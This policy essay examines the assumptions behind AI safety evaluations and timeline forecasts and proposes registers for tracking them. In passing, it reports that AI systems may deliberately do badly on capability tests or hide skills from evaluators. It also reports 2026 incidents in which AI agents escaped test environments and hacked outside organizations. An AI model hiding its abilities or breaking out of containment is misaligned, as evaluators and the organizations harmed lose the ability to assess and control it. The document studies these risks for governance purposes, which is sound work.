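The 2026 evidence on continuity is hard to interpret. Analysts disagree about how much of Anthropic's recent progress came in a single jump with its Mythos models. Even a clear jump over time wouldn't refute the assumption, because outsiders don't know how much computing power and research effort went into those models. Shah and colleagues also count research done by AI as an input, so a developer could attribute almost any jump to that research. To make the assumption testable, a developer would have to record the inputs and the expected scores before training each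 model.

Shah and colleagues mention another assumption outside their list of five, that dangerous abilities will arise in advanced models from centralized developers. If someone could obtain the same abilities by combining parts that are easy to reproduce, safeguards on any one part would not stop them. The paper's extended abstract lists only four of the five assumptions and mentions the other, that the current approach will continue, only in a qualifying phrase. Someone who read only the abstract could miss that assumption, even though its failure would force DeepMind to rethink the whole plan. A register avoids this by keeping every assumption in one place.

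### What safety tests assume

Shah and colleagues think it is appropriate to argue that current models could not cause severe harm even if they tried. Developers support this argument with evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) examine the assumptions behind these tests and propose that regulators require developers to state and defend those assumptions. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

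To test an existing model, evaluators list the ways it could cause harm and design proxy tasks, which are safer tasks meant to stand in for the dangerous ones. They then try to get the model to do these proxy tasks. If it can't, they infer that it can't do the dangerous ones either. To anticipate future models, they test for precursors, which are abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. If a model shows a precursor, the developer is supposed to stop until it has taken sufficient precautions.

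Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind the tests of existing models and seven behind the forecasts:

| Models | Assumption | Can developers justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | Evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause harm | Perhaps for misuse; much harder for AI acting on its own |
| Existing | A model that fails the proxy task would fail the dangerous task | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for AI acting on its own |
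| Existing | Evaluators have drawn out the model's full relevant abilities | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for AI acting on its own |
| Future | Evaluators have considered every way the next models could cause harm | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for AI acting on its own |
| Future | The proxy tasks measure the precursors | Similar difficulties to proxy tasks for existing models |
| Future | Dangerous abilities can't appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
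| Future | Evaluators have drawn out the precursors | Similar difficulties to drawing out existing abilities |
| Future | The gap between precursor and danger is large enough to catch | Not robustly |
| Future | Evaluators are tracking everything that improves abilities | Perhaps, if developers must report honestly |
| Future | Evaluators can forecast abilities accurately | Not yet, because they have no track record |

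Misuse is easier to assess than harm from an AI system acting on its own, because evaluators only have to be better than human attackers at finding what the model can do. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training. A system acting on its own might use methods no person would think of, or deliberately do badly on the test.

Evaluations can establish that a model has an ability much more firmly than that it lacks one, because a failed test can be very misleading. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71 percent on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

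If a dangerous ability follows soon after its precursor, periodic tests may not detect the precursor in time. Suppose a developer runs its tests each time computing power grows fourfold, and a dangerous ability appears at three times the computing power of its precursor. If the precursor appears just after one test, the dangerous ability will appear before the next. Testing at every doubling would detect the precursor in time, but the developer doesn't know in advance how wide the gap is. If DeepMind's continuity assumption holds, a wide gap is more likely but not guaranteed.

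### A rule that could stop almost everything

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions and justifications, unless publication would itself be dangerous, and that outside experts review them. Regulators could halt development, and some uses of existing models, if tests showed too high a probability of danger, if the developer provided no list of assumptions, or if reviewers found its justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

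One objection is that this would stop almost all advanced AI development, since Barnett and Thiergart say that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions. The standard is also stricter than it looks. If ten assumptions were independent and each had a 95 percent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold would be about 60 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, each assumption would need about a 99.5 percent chance of holding.

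Barnett and Thiergart accept that development should halt when developers can't justify the assumptions. They would still have evaluators run the tests, which provide useful information, but would not let developers use the results to argue that a system is safe. Their case for a halt is strongest for AI that might act on its own. Training such a system and using it inside the company could be dangerous, so delaying its release would not be enough.

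For other risks, a halt is often more drastic than necessary. An AI developer that couldn't justify its assumptions about misuse could limit a model to vetted users, much as a nuclear plant's operator can narrow a request that looks too risky. An all-or-nothing rule also discourages developers from declaring all their assumptions, because each one gives reviewers another reason to stop the developer. Reviewers would need to look for missing assumptions as well as judge the declared ones.

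Neither DeepMind's five assumptions nor Barnett and Thiergart's ten include the assumption that test environments have no connection to the internet. That assumption proved false at several developers in 2026, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Barnett and Thiergart warn that a capable model might break out of containment, and Shah and colleagues recommend strengthening test environments in advance. But neither list would have prompted a developer to check the connection before each test.

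This assumption would have been much easier to verify than most of the ten. It also becomes more important as the tests improve, because a model stripped of its safety training to draw out its full abilities will do more damage if it can reach real systems. A register should therefore link the two entries, so that nobody strengthens the test without rechecking the isolation.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

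The European Union comes closest to requiring a register of this kind. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models on the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

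Before releasing a model, developers that sign the Code send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions serve as signposts, though the Code doesn't call them that. Developers must revisit the risk assessment and update the report if one of the conditions occurs, or if they have other reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". Such grounds can include a serious incident or near miss, a significant change in the model's abilities, and evidence that test results don't reflect how the model behaves outside testing.

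To update a report, the developer must repeat the full risk assessment. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. The developer must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of its approval, without redactions unless national security law requires them. With some exceptions, developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

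The Code also requires a developer to estimate, for certain risks, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, and to give the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. When the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin, which hedges against two of the assumptions most likely to fail: that tests capture a model's full abilities and that people won't get around its safeguards.

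However, the Code doesn't require a complete list of assumptions, and each developer chooses the conditions that would undermine its own justification, so it could choose ones too extreme ever to occur. The developer must update the report before deliberately changing a model on the market, but otherwise only has to do so within a "reasonable" time. The public may see only a summary.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers don't have to disclose decisions such as what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing. Signatories to the Code must keep track of their key decisions to show the AI Office they are following it. This partly answers the concern, but an official still has to know which decisions to ask about. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them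 visible without telling developers what to choose. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds a similar problem with tests for biological risks. Developers use different methods and baselines, so their results are hard to compare, and regulators can see little of how developers respond to new findings.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules by demanding documents, running its own tests and requesting corrections. The hacking incidents are an early test of those powers. Under the Code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. But Euronews reports that the incidents have raised questions about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. A model still in testing may not yet have a report to update. *The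 EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that developers had to report one incident, involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, but that similar future incidents may fall outside the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

### Proposals from 2026

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a document called a Validity Case, in which an institution states a claim based on AI, the evidence and assumptions behind it, and the uses they justify. The paper concerns decisions about people, not catastrophes. In one example, a system predicts how long job applicants would stay, and an employer takes a short predicted stay as a sign of laziness. Even if the prediction is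 accurate, the data don't support the employer's added assumption.

A Validity Case also specifies what happens when a justification fails. The institution might permit fewer uses, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider earlier decisions. This would give regulators more options than Barnett and Thiergart's halt. For instance, if evaluators found that they hadn't drawn out a model's full abilities, the developer could withdraw the claim that the model can't help with cyberattacks and limit access while it ran better tests.

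Mukundan and colleagues also explain that if two explanations predict exactly the same observations, more observations of the same kind can't settle which is true. For example, a model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill or may be hiding it, and repeating the test won't help if both would produce the same result. A register should record such an assumption as untestable by that method, so that a long series of failed tests doesn't make it look better supported than it is.

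General work on risk management is less helpful. Ziosi and colleagues find that most AI standards predate today's general-purpose systems, and that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI. They identify open problems but don't propose specific solutions. To keep the scope manageable, they also leave out monitoring, review and record-keeping, the parts of risk management where an assumption register would belong.

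## A register for a published AI timeline forecast

Under British government guidance, analysts should log their assumptions, and auditors have checked how well they do it. The auditors' findings help show what a register for an AI forecast should contain and how it could go wrong.

### How British departments log their assumptions

The guidance grew out of the collapse in 2012 of the government's competition to choose a company to run trains on the West Coast Main Line, a major railway. According to the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022), bidders had received incorrect information, partly because of errors in models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance* (2013) cites the competition as a reason to take checks on models seriously. The Treasury afterward set up a working group, which wrote the first edition of the AQuA Book.

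An assumption log might not have saved the competition, because finding a calculation error like the bug in the AI Futures Project's first model requires checking the model itself.

One example log, *Assumptions and caveats log*, rates each assumption green, amber or red for quality and again for impact. For quality, green can mean recent, validated data, amber a good source that is a few years old, and red little more than an opinion. For impact, green means that changing the assumption hardly affects the results. Assumptions with poor evidence and a large impact need the most work. For the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, one of these is METR's guess that AI causes about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration.

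Departments keep these logs unevenly. The National Audit Office examined 12 models in four departments and found some good records, but also missing logs, assumptions overdue for an update, and gaps in the supporting evidence. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, forecasts its staffing needs partly from assumptions about how long each task takes, and could not always show where those assumptions came from. We can't tell from 12 models how common such problems are among the 962 that departments considered critical. But in a guide for audit committees, the National Audit Office lists unrealistic assumptions among the weaknesses it continues to find.

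The auditors found that reviewers often worked in the same team as the people who built the model. In one department's accounts, they found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that only the modeling teams had checked. They also saw little evidence that departments made contingency plans for plausible but unwanted events. The standard log has no field for a response, which may contribute to this.

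### The fields of an AI register

The Society for Risk Analysis' *Analysis Quality Test Battery* (2019), a checklist for judging risk analyses, includes tests of whether analysts have explained their important assumptions in language decision-makers understand and evaluated the risk that each is wrong. With ABP's signposts and responses added, the fields for an AI forecast are:

| Field | Contents | Who fills it in |
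|---|---|---|
| Assumption | A statement that could turn out to be false | Forecaster |
| Place in the model | The input, equation or condition that depends on it | Forecaster |
| Evidence | The sources, who has seen them, and how strong they are | Forecaster |
| Effect of failure | How far the result would move, and in which direction | Forecaster |
| Earliest failure | The first date on which it could plausibly fail | Forecaster |
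| Signpost | An observation, a threshold and a date for checking | Forecaster |
| Watcher | A named person or organization that has agreed to check | Forecaster and watcher |
| Response | How to revise the forecast, and what to do about the change | Forecaster for the revision, user for the action |
| History | Every change to the row, with its date and reason | Forecaster |

The field for the earliest date an assumption could fail needs adapting. Dewar's planners made assumptions about the future, but many of a forecaster's assumptions are about the present and may already be false. For these, the field should record the earliest date someone could find out whether the assumption is true.

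### Five rows for the November 2026 forecast

Suppose the register for the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues includes only assumptions whose failure would move one of the forecast's main dates by more than six months.

This rule excludes some assumptions that look important. One of the group's methods uses Anthropic employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. Tadepalli says these came from informal polls that staff answered with emoji, and that METR treats them as very loose evidence. The method gives December 2027 if the reports are accurate, and July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and all the speed-up came later. That five-month difference is too small for this assumption to enter the register. Surprisingly, exaggerated reports about the past would make the forecast too late.

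Five assumptions that do qualify are:

| Assumption | Where the forecast uses it | Evidence | Effect if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development | A condition on every date | Weak, because political events are hard to forecast | Later, by an amount that depends on the slowdown |
| AI causes about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration | The speed-up of 1.7 times used to filter the AI Futures Model | A judgment by METR, with most of the evidence redacted | The model's date moves from February 2027 toward the forecasters' August dates |
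| Anthropic's recent pace of progress continues | The simplest extrapolation | Moderate: rising index scores, which could include a one-time jump | That method's date moves from September 2027 to about mid-2028 |
| Test scores reflect the ability to do real research | The link between index scores and research skill | Mixed | Later, perhaps by more than a year |
| The AI Futures Model is still sound | The February 2027 date | Weak, because the model had given the current speed-up less than a 4 percent chance | The February date drops out, leaving dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 |

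The thresholds, check dates and watchers below are illustrations. The forecasters haven't adopted them, and no one has agreed to do the watching.

| Assumption | Could fail or come to light | Signpost | Watcher | Forecasters' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | At any time | A law or agreement delays the largest training runs by at least three months | A policy researcher outside the group | Publish a separate date for a slowed world |
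| AI's share | At the next assessment with access to private data | By the end of June 2027, such an assessment puts the share below 50 percent | METR | Rerun the model with a speed-up of 1.45 times |
| Pace | In May 2027 | Anthropic's best model gains fewer than 11 index points from November to May | The forecasters | Recalculate with the slower pace |
| Real research | When developers next publish internal data | At the end of June 2027, AI's time horizon on OpenAI's internal work is under 30 minutes at 80 percent success | A critic of the forecast | Require higher scores for the milestone |
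| Model | At a measurement in May 2027 | AI's speed-up is outside an 80 percent range that the model gave in advance | Someone who has rebuilt the model | Set the model's date aside until they understand the error |

The 11-point threshold is halfway between two predicted six-month gains. Anthropic's index scores have recently risen about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. In six months they should gain 14.5 points if the recent pace continues and 7.5 if it falls back to the earlier one. The simplest extrapolation gives September 2027, ten months after the forecast. At about half the pace, the same progress would take almost 20 months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some reason to expect the higher score.

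The row on real research uses Naam's comparison of projected and real horizons. The projected horizon for the most capable AI systems was 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes for its internal work. If the 12-minute horizon doubled every four months from October, it would reach 48 minutes by the end of June. A result below 30 minutes would mean that ability on real work is growing much more slowly. In the forecast's favor, Lifland and colleagues mention preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research judgment, although only on tasks whose results the testers could verify.

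### The assumption its authors want to fail

The row on slowdowns is unusual because the forecasters hope the assumption is false. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In ABP's terms, publishing the forecast is partly a shaping action against one of its own assumptions. If the forecast persuades governments to act, the milestone won't arrive in 2027, but the forecast will still have been useful. The register should include a rule, set in advance, that the forecast counts as neither right nor wrong in that case.

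The word "substantial" needs a definition, because otherwise almost anyone in 2028 could find some delay in the previous year and blame it for a missed date. The condition's wording also changed between August and November. The August version requires AI to advance as fast as is technically feasible, so even a mild slowdown would break it, but would not break the November version. The history field should contain both versions, since someone comparing the dates forecast in August and November would otherwise miss the difference.

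The forecasters may not be the best people to watch for political change, so an outside specialist on AI policy would be a better choice for this row. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and finds that its technical predictions mostly held up while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. One scenario is a small sample, but the group's own grading of *AI 2027* shows a similar pattern. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that the scenario had been accurate about AI automating coding in early 2026, but that its prediction that China would bring its AI projects together by midyear had apparently not come true.

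### A signpost that comes too late

The failures in the register would mostly delay the milestone, but a government may worry more about an early arrival. The row on pace therefore needs a second threshold, for faster progress. Suppose Anthropic's model gains 20 points by May, a rate of 40 a year. The wait for the milestone would then shrink from ten months to about seven, moving it from September to June 2027.

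Suppose a government wants inspectors in place before AI systems take over an AI company's research, and preparing them takes six months. By Dewar's warning-time logic, the government can't wait for the May result. If it started then, the inspectors would be ready in November, five months after the earliest arrival date and two months after the date from the simplest extrapolation. To have them ready by June, it must start in December 2026, and even to have them ready by September, it must start in March.

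Checking sooner would not help much, because by February the fast case would be only about 3 points ahead of the current trend (10 points against 7.25), and a single new model could account for that difference. The government would do better to shorten the work that remains after the signpost. If it spends four months before May drafting legal powers and recruiting staff, it will need only two more after the result. It would then be ready in July, in time for September but a month late for the fast case.

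### Who owns the hedges

The AI Futures Project could maintain almost all of the register, but it can't recruit a government's inspectors. Forecasters should be responsible for the assumptions and signposts, and the governments and companies that use the forecast should be responsible for the hedges. Each user also has its own plan, in which "we have until September 2027" may be the load-bearing assumption, so two users of the same forecast may need different hedges.

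The Government Analysis Function divides work on an analysis among a commissioner who requests it, an analyst who does it, an assurer who checks it and an approver who confirms that the checks were adequate. The analyst and the assurer must be different people. The commissioner is supposed to explain, if possible, how different degrees of uncertainty would affect the decision.

Usually nobody commissions a public forecast, so nobody has told the forecasters which errors would be harmful. A government could supply this information by adding its own sheet to the register, listing its decisions, how long each would take to carry out, and the date or probability that would change it. It could keep that sheet private. Having a separate sheet would also let the government use the forecasters' dates without accepting their case for a pause.

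### Choosing hedges without choosing a date

A user can't easily choose hedges when forecasts differ by years. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with what a government must be able to do across many possible crises, instead of preparing for the most likely one. It cites Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people can spread without symptoms.

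Planners first build a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats, and AI-assisted cyber threats. Within each class they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and look for scenarios covering all eight combinations. Next, they list capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing the deployment of an AI system. Then, for every scenario, they judge whether each capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

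Finally, the government applies a decision rule. A "no-regret" rule favors capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, while a worst-case rule favors those that are essential in the most severe scenarios. For example, a government might be considering a lead agency for AI emergencies and a system for cutting off rented computing power. Under the no-regret rule, it would choose the agency, which would help whether superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027 or 2032 and could oversee a slowdown if countries agreed to one. Under the worst-case rule, it would choose the cut-off system, which might help in only one scenario in ten but could be the only thing that works there.

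In a pilot study, capabilities for mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule, except one that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilizing institutions met that standard in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing deployment. If the pattern holds, a government could start on coordination before settling its view of the forecasts. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking existing contacts with AI companies and allied regulators, both of which cost relatively little.

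The pilot is weak evidence for any particular ranking. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They also found that some loss-of-control scenarios require 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. Adopting one or two inexpensive hedges might then achieve little, even if each looks sensible on its own.

The method still involves some prediction, because when every scenario has equal weight, the most common type of scenario in the library will dominate the results. Twelve of the 15 scenarios in an American planning exercise concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress. A government that doubts the 2027 forecast should therefore add slower scenarios before relying on the rankings.

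The method covers which capabilities a government should have but not when to invest in them. A register's signposts can supply the timing. The government could name a lead agency now, then begin work on a cut-off system if Anthropic's model gains 20 points by May.

### Boilerplate, vague signposts and moved thresholds

Lists of assumptions easily become boilerplate. "AI progress may differ from expectations" is true of every forecast and would never cause anyone to change one. Requiring an effect and a response for every row would remove most entries like this, because the people writing them would have nothing to put in those fields. A forecaster could also test whether reviewers read the register by planting a false entry in a draft, much as Britain's energy department trains analysts on a deliberately sabotaged model.

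People can still disagree about whether a precise signpost has been reached. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's scores are rising ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, so the same data could fall on either side of a threshold of 1.5. The register should specify the analysis as well as the threshold. It should also require the exact figure, since "less than two" could describe the 1.97 that METR calculated.

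Companies could also manipulate a signpost. Anthropic calculates its own index and decides when to publish scores, so it could make progress look slower by holding back a result until after the May check. Using the date a model became available to employees, as METR did, would make this harder, though only someone with inside access could confirm the date. Adding a signpost from an independent source, such as Epoch AI's public index, would also help. An organization with much to gain could still mislead observers, so a forecaster should give less weight to any row that depends on one company's word.

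Forecasters may be tempted to move a threshold when they don't like the result. The history field can't prevent this, but it makes the change visible, especially if someone outside the group keeps a dated copy. Some changes are justified, as when METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026 and thresholds based on the old set needed updating. After such a change, the forecaster should report the result under both the old and new rules. If the forecast holds only under the new rule, readers can then judge the reason for the change.

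### Shared failures and borrowed forecasts

Separate rows can make the assumptions look independent. Suppose each of the five has a 15 percent chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 percent. If the assumptions about AI's share, pace and the model all fail together or not at all, the chance falls to 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 percent. All five are then more likely to hold, but a single discovery could invalidate three of them at once.

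Three of the rows could fail for the same reason. If Anthropic's recent progress came mostly from a one-time improvement in training, AI's share would be lower than METR thinks, the pace would drop, and the model would have been filtering for the wrong speed-up. Tadepalli offers some evidence for a cause other than AI's help. Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals on public tests, although its reported progress in automating research looks more like OpenAI's than like the acceleration METR describes at Anthropic. The register should group these three rows and include the date that would result if all three failed. Testing that one combination takes far less work than testing all 31 combinations of failures.

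A related problem is that forecasters use each other's estimates. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI's help with coding doubles every five months. This was longer than the survey data suggested because he partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Averaging Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's therefore counts some of Lifland's opinion twice. METR's assessment has even wider influence, since both the November forecast and much of the commentary on that forecast rely on it.

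Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has a partial solution for assumptions shared between models. Two of its staffing models depend on the same assumption about how quickly people move from one benefit to another, and a group of analysts and other specialists agrees on assumptions that affect more than one model. AI forecasters could similarly share a register row, with a single entry for METR's 80 percent and a list of every forecast that uses it. Any correction to the row would then reach all of those forecasts, but so would any error, so the row would need more checking than the others.

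### Upkeep and undue credit

Forecasters may not have time to keep a register. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter, but its second-quarter update appeared on August 16. Lifland and colleagues attribute the delay to other publications and changes to the model. Government officials similarly told auditors that the people who request models sometimes allow too little time and money for checking them.

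Keeping the list short is the best answer to this. If each of the five rows takes half an hour a month, the register takes 30 hours a year, much less than rebuilding a model. *Frequently Asked Questions*, guidance for British government analysts, adds that complete logs help them explain their work and resist unrealistic demands. The AQuA Book also suggests giving some data a "sunset date", after which analysts should refresh or review them. If every row had one, readers could tell when an entry was overdue for review.

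The hardest objection to answer is that a tidy register can make a weak estimate look strong. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published the November forecast quickly and that the modeling might contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. A reader who sees five neat rows with thresholds and named watchers might assume that someone has verified the forecast date. The government's experience is also a warning, since departments approved some models for use that did not meet their own standards for checking.

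Forecasters can reduce this risk by displaying the weakest evidence next to the headline date. For the November forecast, the line might read, "Likely 2027, if nobody slows development; relies on a judgment whose main evidence is redacted." They can also publish the date that results when the three related assumptions fail together. Researchers could easily test whether readers would then trust the forecast to the right degree, which is still an open question. They could show one group the forecast alone and another the forecast with its register, then ask both how likely they think a superhuman AI researcher is in 2027 and how confident they are. If the second group were more confident but couldn't name the forecast's main weaknesses, the register would be doing harm.
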